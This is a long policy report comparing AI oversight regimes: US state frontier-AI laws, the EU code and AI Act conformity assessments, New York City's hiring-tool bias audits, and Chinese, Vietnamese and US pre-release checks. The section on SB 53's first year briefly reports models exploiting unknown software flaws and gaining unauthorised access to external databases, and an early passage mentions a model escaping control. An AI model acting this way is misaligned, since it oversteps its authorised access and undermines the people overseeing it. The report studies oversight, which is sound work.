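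The incident reports that states receive may be very brief. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. New York and California also have a field for whether the incident involved internal use, and Illinois's form must include one. A developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to, so a state told that a model escaped control may never learn why. The code requires the first report to include the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. New York could close some of this gap, since its act lets the new office consider requiring more information after an incident.

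Each state can also let developers meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require a copy of every report. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits.

California, New York and Illinois all exempt the reports from their public records laws. The public will instead see anonymised yearly summaries, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out most of the interesting details to keep readers from guessing which company a report came from.

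### Use inside the company

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. For example, a developer's staff may let it write code with access to the company's own systems, or use it to train its successor. The state laws do not count this internal use as deployment, so it does not trigger a transparency report.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send state officials a confidential summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. A developer may propose another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer sets that schedule and tells the state. In New York, the office must agree to it, and Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement.

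Because a developer must summarise "any" assessments it makes, one that makes none has nothing to send, unless its framework commits it to making them. The framework must describe how the developer assesses internal risks, but the developer decides how often to do so.

The EU code has no separate quarterly report. Its Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to build or oversee other models, and what it plans to develop over the next six months. But the report is due when a model goes on the market, so a powerful model that the company uses only internally might never have one.

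### Whistleblowers

Often only an employee can tell an official that a published claim is false. California protects "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

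Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The person who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing. In court, an employee only has to show that speaking up was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action if the employee had not spoken up.

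The Illinois law's provision for internal whistleblower reporting, which Davis Wright Tremaine counts among the law's distinctive features, sets it apart from New York's law but is worded almost identically to California's. More importantly, the Illinois act omits California's burden of proof and its right to recover legal fees. It also rules out private lawsuits for violations of the act, and its list of fines does not mention retaliation. An employee fired in retaliation would have to find a remedy elsewhere, probably in the state's general Whistleblower Act.

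New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Earlier drafts included both whistleblower protection and outside audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code treats a ban on retaliation as one example of a "healthy risk culture", which is weaker than prohibiting retaliation outright, though the EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies.

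### Outside evaluators

The state laws require developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but not to use any. A developer's framework must describe how it approaches "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and safeguards, and each transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could meet the reporting requirement by saying so, as long as its framework had not committed it to using them.

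The EU code, by contrast, requires external evaluation, with two exceptions. Signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

The company can skip outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To claim this, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences. The company must also know of no other change likely to raise the risk materially. This exception suits a cheaper, weaker version of an existing product and should rarely help a company releasing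 its best model yet.

The other exception applies if the company searches early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become a common excuse while good evaluators are scarce, although the company has to explain to the AI Office how it met the condition.

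### The first year of SB 53

The leading developers were publishing frameworks before SB 53 required them to. California's legislators acknowledged this in the act, but found that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for the new law, separate from its older safety policy.

Consistency is still a problem a year later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie, November 2026) lists the proper level of detail in a framework among the choices California has yet to make. Until it does, one company can publish numerical limits while another describes its attitude to risk in general terms, and readers have no official standard for comparing them. The study also treats how to sort incident reports as unsettled, and says California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious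 incidents.

The study reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and it predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. The state definition can miss these incidents when nobody is hurt.

The study's title describes the theory behind the law, that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. So far, officials trust companies' claims much more than they verify them. SB 53 lets officials read incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and lets the attorney general sue. It does not itself give them a right to inspect a developer's test logs or see its unredacted framework. An outsider can check that a transparency report exists and covers the required topics, but can't tell whether a company ran the tests it describes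 or left an incident unreported.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this weakness before the law took effect, arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie authors are more hopeful, and some of them have since moved to organizations with a direct stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the California office that receives the incident reports. The advocacy group's argument better fits what the statute provides.

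### When companies write their own criteria

SB 53 makes a large developer's promises legally binding. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. An auditor in Illinois will use the framework as a checklist because it is the most specific statement of the company's duties.

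A company can more easily comply with its own framework if it promises little. Suppose developer A promises to give outside biologists three weeks with every new model before release, while developer B promises to "consider external input where appropriate". Both then release a model after two weeks of outside testing. A has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while B has complied with the same testing. A's lawyers will probably advise it to adopt B's wording in next year's framework.

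The fines may be too small to make developers comply by themselves. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. An auditor's public finding of non-compliance might worry these companies more. Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure, since the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large ones.

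Defenders of the approach reply that publication exposes weak promises. Anyone can compare the two frameworks and see that A commits to something B doesn't. Journalists can write about the difference, business customers can ask B to explain it, and legislators can copy A's wording into the next law. California's legislators made a version of this argument when they found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Americans for Responsible Innovation, despite its criticism, accepts that SB 53 lets the public and independent experts critique company practices.

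Publication works well against vague promises if someone with influence over the company reads the documents and cares. It works less well when a limit looks precise but is badly chosen. A promise to stop at a score of 80 on a hacking test sounds stricter than B's wording, but only a specialist who knows the test could tell whether a model that scores 80 is already too dangerous. Publication also can't reveal that a company has quietly broken a strong promise.

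The EU code partly addresses the quality of the promises. At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks its models pose now and over the following year. B would have to defend its wording to the AI Office, which can compare it with A's. But the company still makes the assessment itself, and the code requires it to use the "state of the art", which experts in the field disagree about.

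## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 and its implementing rule prescribe the calculation that every auditor of an automated hiring tool must make. Employers therefore do not set their own audit criteria, and two auditors with the same data should get the same result.

### From the tool to the notice

Suppose a retailer leases software that reads résumés and picks applicants to interview. If the software carries enough weight for the law to apply, the retailer needs a yearly audit by someone with no stake in the retailer or the vendor. This is true even if people make the final choice, because the law covers screening at any stage. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) gives the details and combines the law with the 2023 rule.

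The auditor normally works from historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain where that data came from. The rule doesn't define "statistically significant" or set a minimum number of applicants.

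Before it uses the tool, the retailer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The retailer must also post the date it began using the tool. It does not have to send any of this to the city.

At least ten business days before using such a tool, the retailer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the retailer can refuse to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The notice does not have to include the audit results.

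### The calculation

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

- Selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the retailer's software selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the results are as follows.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
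|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, so a woman's chance of selection was three-quarters of a man's. The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1.00.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to people. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

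Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, an auditor using the scoring formula would report a ratio of 0.92. The ratio would be the same even if the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them were men, which would make women a third as likely as men to get an interview.

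The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories come from a form that large US employers already file with the federal government. Its two sex categories and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combined groups. The combined groups matter because a tool could select men and women at similar rates, and Black and white applicants at similar rates, while selecting few Black women. The ratios exclude applicants whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. The auditor must report how many there are, but the rule sets no limit on their number.

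### No pass mark

Local Law 144 requires the retailer to publish the result, but not to fix the software or stop using it, even if the ratio is 0.75 or 0.10.

US employment practice does have a threshold, the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines on hiring tests. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate is a sign of possible disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The retailer's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports, describes the rule as a convention rather than a law. A ratio under 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but an employer with a higher ratio could still lose in court.

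A low ratio can therefore expose an employer to liability under other laws. In New York State, according to the law firm Schwartz & Perry, if a worker shows that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The worker's lawyer could use the retailer's published table as initial evidence. Federal enforcement is a smaller threat than when the city wrote its rule, because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority.

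Employers have little incentive to publish their ratios, because a good ratio brings them little benefit and a bad one gives potential opponents evidence against them.

### Small groups

With few applicants, a single decision can change the ratio a lot. If a tool selects 8 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women, the women's ratio is 0.75. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.50.

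Even with 350 applicants, the retailer's result could be due to chance. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in 19. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The rule does not require the auditor to report a margin of error, so a reader sees 0.75 in both cases.

The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must give a reason and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In one of the city's examples, a tool assesses 2,571 applicants and selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women among them. Their impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one of the 14 combined ratios below 0.8. Selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90, so there is good statistical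 reason to be wary of the figure. But leaving it out would also remove the only result likely to attract attention.

A percentage is the wrong kind of cut-off here, because reliability depends mostly on the number of people in a group. An auditor could omit a group of 1,900 from a sample of 100,000, even though that group is easily large enough to measure. Another of the city's examples has only 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include a group of four, which makes up 2.4% of the data.

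That group of four, all Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, also helps set the benchmark for the other groups' ratios. Three of them scored above the median, so their scoring rate of 75% ties for the highest. White men have a rate of 35% and a ratio of 0.47. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100%, and the white men's ratio would have fallen to about 0.35 without any change in their own scores.

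### What the ratio misses

The impact ratio measures how evenly a tool selects people across groups, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large sample, even though it would be useless to the employer. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. The app could still do very well in a bias audit if its scores were equally meaningless for every group.

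The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool measures anything the job requires, so the results can mislead in either direction. A warehouse test of lifting heavy boxes might produce a low impact ratio for women and still be fair if the job consists of lifting them. A "culture fit" score might produce high ratios even though it has no connection with performance.

The first US government settlement over discrimination by hiring software, in 2023, concerned a tutoring company whose system automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit doesn't cover age, so it could have missed this if the system rejected older men and women of every race at similar rates. The audit also doesn't cover disability, which is harder to measure with a ratio. For example, a video interview tool that marks down unusual speech may affect very few applicants, each in a different way. The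 law addresses disability mainly through the notice that applicants must receive, which tells them how to ask for an accommodation.

The ratio can also hide a large gap when a tool accepts nearly everyone. If it passes 99% of men and 80% of women, it rejects 1% of men and 20% of women, but the women's ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths line.

Pooling records can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a large firm's tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small firm using the same tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50 at the small firm but 0.96 in the pooled data, and the small firm may publish the pooled figure. Mixing different jobs in one calculation can also hide a problem. Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found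 tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

### The case for a simple number

Supporters of the law can point out that an auditor needs only a table of applicants and outcomes, not access to the vendor's code. The same formula works for a simple statistical model and the latest language model. Because the summary includes the number of applicants and the rate for each group, anyone can check the arithmetic.

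Auditors give the idea some support. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) draws on interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Data & Society held with auditors and other experts between June 2023 and January 2024. It gives the number of interviewees as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The report counts the standard test as one of the law's few successes, and auditors said that the law had led some companies to adopt wider responsible AI practices. One interviewee called the law a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

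However, ratios from different employers are less comparable than they look. The same software can produce different ratios at a bank and at a supermarket because different people apply, or because one uses it to reject the weakest tenth of applicants and the other to pick the best. Job seekers also lack the comparison that matters most to them, between the tool and the managers it replaces. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be fairer than those managers, but employers don't have to publish a ratio for them.

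A simple number is still worth having because it can show that something needs investigating, and employers can produce it with little effort from records they should be keeping anyway. The law would be more useful if it told employers what to do after a bad result.

### How many employers publish audits

*Null Compliance* investigated how many employers were following the law a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

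The missing reports do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible report might not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring for the law to apply. It may also have ignored the law, or put the report where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

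The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Still, Groves also found published audits from only around 20 employers in the city.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct, since some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Yet auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

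These accounts fit the incentive that the law creates, and selective publication is a more plausible explanation than almost every tool performing well. They do not prove that employers hide bad results, because the interviews were few and nobody has seen the missing reports. Gaps in the published reports also suggest selective disclosure. Employers had used the 2% exception to leave out information for 20% of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

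Even the published reports were unlikely to help applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help applicants decide whether to apply.

### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. If the department detects the violations, a year of using one tool could cost an employer about $547,000, which is a large sum for a small business.

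In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's policies and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

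The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published bias audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office for these reviews, although both were available.

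None of the 17 potential violations has been confirmed. They are still worrying, because the sample should have made compliance look better than it was. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers and civil liberties campaigners. The review therefore could not show how many other companies should have posted an audit but had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them, and most who complained by telephone would not have got through. The Comptroller found that the law allowed the department to investigate on its own initiative, but that it rarely did so. The study by Cornell and its partners had assumed that the department lacked this power.

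Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm advises employers on these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department promised to publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, track complaints centrally, monitor whether audits are up to date, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

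### What the city has changed since

Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which should help with data-heavy investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

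In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, The Chief reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement. Levine could also reverse the department's refusal, made before the change of leadership, to look for violations without a complaint.

The audit requirement appears unchanged. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directs employers to the 2021 law and its implementing rule. Additional investigators could catch employers that post a defective audit, but they would find it harder to act against an employer that says its tool carries too little weight to be covered. The department wrote the test for how much weight is enough, so Levine could propose a broader one without waiting for the City Council to amend the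 law.

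## Checks before release by providers, outside bodies and governments

In New York City, an employer can use a hiring tool with a very poor impact ratio as long as it publishes the ratio. The EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a hiring tool goes on sale, but the seller will carry it out alone. Outside bodies will assess a much smaller group of systems under the Act, mainly biometric software and AI in regulated products. In China and the United States, government officials review some AI services or models before the public can use them.

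### The new dates

The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 is now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the arrival of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so companies may have to comply before the standards are finished.

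A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new copies as well as those already sold. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

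The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. Most hiring software changes too often to stay exempt for long, but a vendor might delay a useful redesign to keep the exemption.

### A hiring system and the provider's own check

Suppose a vendor plans to launch software in January 2028 that ranks applicants for shop jobs. The vendor is the "provider", the company responsible for the assessment. Its software has to meet the requirements in the act's third chapter, which the law firm page Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces. The vendor must do the following:

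- identify foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the product's life
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias
- build in automatic logs
- give employers instructions that explain the software's accuracy and limits
- make it possible for a person to oversee the software and overrule it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

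The EU act requires a system to pass but does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between men and women, so the provider has to decide what counts as passing. The vendor might decide that an impact ratio of 0.85 is acceptable, and would have to justify that figure in its records. New York prescribes how to calculate the ratio but has no pass mark.

Those records form the technical file, which describes the software's purpose, how the vendor built it, the data, the test results, the arrangements for human oversight and any planned changes. The vendor must keep the file for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

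The vendor then carries out the procedure called internal control. Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, lists three steps. First, the vendor checks that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the act's requirements. Next, it examines the technical file to judge whether the software meets the requirements listed above. Finally, it checks that how it developed the software and how it will monitor it after sale match the file.

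The last step is the closest to an audit because it can reveal that a bias test described in the file was never run. But the checkers work for the company that wrote the file, and no outsider has to read it before the software goes on sale.

If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the software in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file later, and the vendor risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the software breaks the rules. The fine deters vendors only if the authorities have enough skilled staff to examine files, and the EU has already cited delays in setting up those authorities.

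### A biometric system and the outside body

A second company sells software that searches recorded video from a football stadium for the faces of banned fans. Under the AI Act, this is remote biometric identification, one of the few listed uses for which an outside body may have to carry out the assessment. Separately, data protection law may stop a club from using the software.

A provider of biometric software may need an outside assessment by a notified body, depending on whether it has applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that a company can follow to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider that has fully applied them may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body, unless official "common specifications"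 are available and the provider follows those instead. Fewer biometric systems may therefore face an outside assessment once the missing standards are available.

The notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical file. It can ask for training and test data and run its own tests. It may look at the model's internal parameters only when other reasonable methods are not enough. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and periodically audits the quality management system. If the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

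| Stage | Software that ranks job applicants | Software that searches stadium video for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Company writes the technical file and sets up a quality management system | The same |
| Assessment | Company checks its own work | Notified body, unless the company qualifies for internal control and chooses it |
| Certificate | None | Valid for up to four years, if a notified body made the assessment |
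| Declaration and CE mark | Company signs the declaration and adds the mark | The same, with the notified body's number beside the mark |
| Registration | Public EU database | Public EU database for a private buyer; a non-public section for police use |

Notified bodies also need the right expertise. The Digital Omnibus introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each body may assess. The stadium company would probably need a body with the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video.

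If the company had built the software on its own general-purpose model, it would apply to the Commission instead. The Commission would assign a notified body to act on its behalf, though the company would still pay that body directly.

### Why most systems avoid an outside assessment

Seven of the eight listed areas rely on internal control alone. They include hiring, education, credit and policing, where a bad decision can seriously damage someone's life. According to the act's recitals, certifiers have experience with product safety, but these systems carry different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should be limited at first. The Commission can later extend it to the other areas, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

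That is a sensible reason to start slowly, since an inexperienced assessor could wrongly certify a discriminatory hiring tool. But the Commission will have trouble judging how well internal control works if the main evidence is companies' self-assessments.

In regulated products, by contrast, an AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment under its own law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these product laws and found that this rule misses some dangerous systems. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors.

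One example is custom-made medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An error could kill a patient, but a custom-made device generally does not need an outside assessment unless it is a high-risk implant. The AI Act therefore doesn't treat the software as high-risk on this ground. Adding AI can also make a previously low-risk product more dangerous without changing its category.

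Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in the procedures themselves, because some product laws allowed an outside body to examine the product without auditing how the company manages quality. The Digital Omnibus closes much of this gap by also requiring an assessment of the quality management system. It keeps the classification rule and confirms that manufacturers can still avoid assessment by an outside body where the law covering their product lets them rely on harmonised standards.

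The Omnibus also removes machinery from the AI Act's assessment system. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until 28 January 2028, bodies already approved under other product laws can assess AI in those products without having applied for approval under the AI Act, if national authorities have checked their independence and competence.

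### Changes that need a new assessment

A company that has passed the assessment must repeat it after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

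*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this definition to a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider and require it to carry out the new assessment.

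Under the Digital Omnibus, the original vendor must then give the retailer its technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. These duties don't apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

CERRE also describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies.
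- It periodically retrains the software on the latest 12 months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Changing the hiring software's weights, using it for all vacancies, or letting it continue to learn after sale could each change who gets an interview. Using it for all vacancies looks the most likely to need a new assessment, because the provider had assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs. New weights should be acceptable if the provider tested the full range of settings, but not if it tested only the defaults. If the software continues to learn after sale, the provider can avoid a new assessment by specifying the expected changes in the technical file.

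A provider therefore has an incentive to describe its first assessment broadly, so that later changes count as planned. A broad description ought to require more testing, but under internal control the provider also decides whether it has tested enough.

The definition works least well when systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to detect patients who deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets its alarms according to the first system's risk score. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, and the update needs no new assessment because the provider had planned it. But it also changes what the scores mean, so the second system may miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed that system.

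A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it is unclear whether a recruiter who merely asks the same chatbot to summarise CVs does too. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers, a result that would also suit some companies that supported its research series, such as Microsoft. The Commission has issued guidelines with practical examples of high-risk systems, according to IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

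### The Commission's own evaluations

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not go through conformity assessment. Their providers have separate duties, which many meet by following the EU's code of practice. The Commission supervises these providers.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is not enough to tell whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk,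 restrict the model or withdraw it.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A provider can release a model without waiting for an evaluation, so the powers don't create a licensing system. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish the results, so the public record may not show how often it uses the power.

The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office further powers over many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The office's staff can enter the company's EU premises, copy records and question employees, and the office can appoint outside auditors. The office must publish any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding. A chatbot's users might therefore learn that the product failed an inspection, but not learn about an evaluation of the underlying model.

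### China and Vietnam

China requires a check before the public can use many generative AI services. Under its 2023 rules, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Providers can do the testing themselves or hire an assessor, but the authorities must accept the filing.

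Unlike the EU act, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. Under requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, the assessor samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These numbers make results easy to compare, but much of what they measure is political. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values", so a model could fail for giving an accurate answer about the Communist Party. An article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use.

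Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the European system. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before use and again after a significant change. The prime minister decides the list of high-risk systems that need a certificate from a registered or recognised outside body. Providers of the rest can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. The government can require outside assessment for more systems by changing the list, much as the Commission can by amending the rules for hiring and the other listed uses.

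### The American framework

The US has no general federal law requiring a check before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets access after those partners, so the total delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. A classified process determines which models are covered.

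Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to an analysis in Just Security, the order still creates the benchmark that a compulsory system would need.

The government soon went beyond voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Later in June, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to initially limit its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default.

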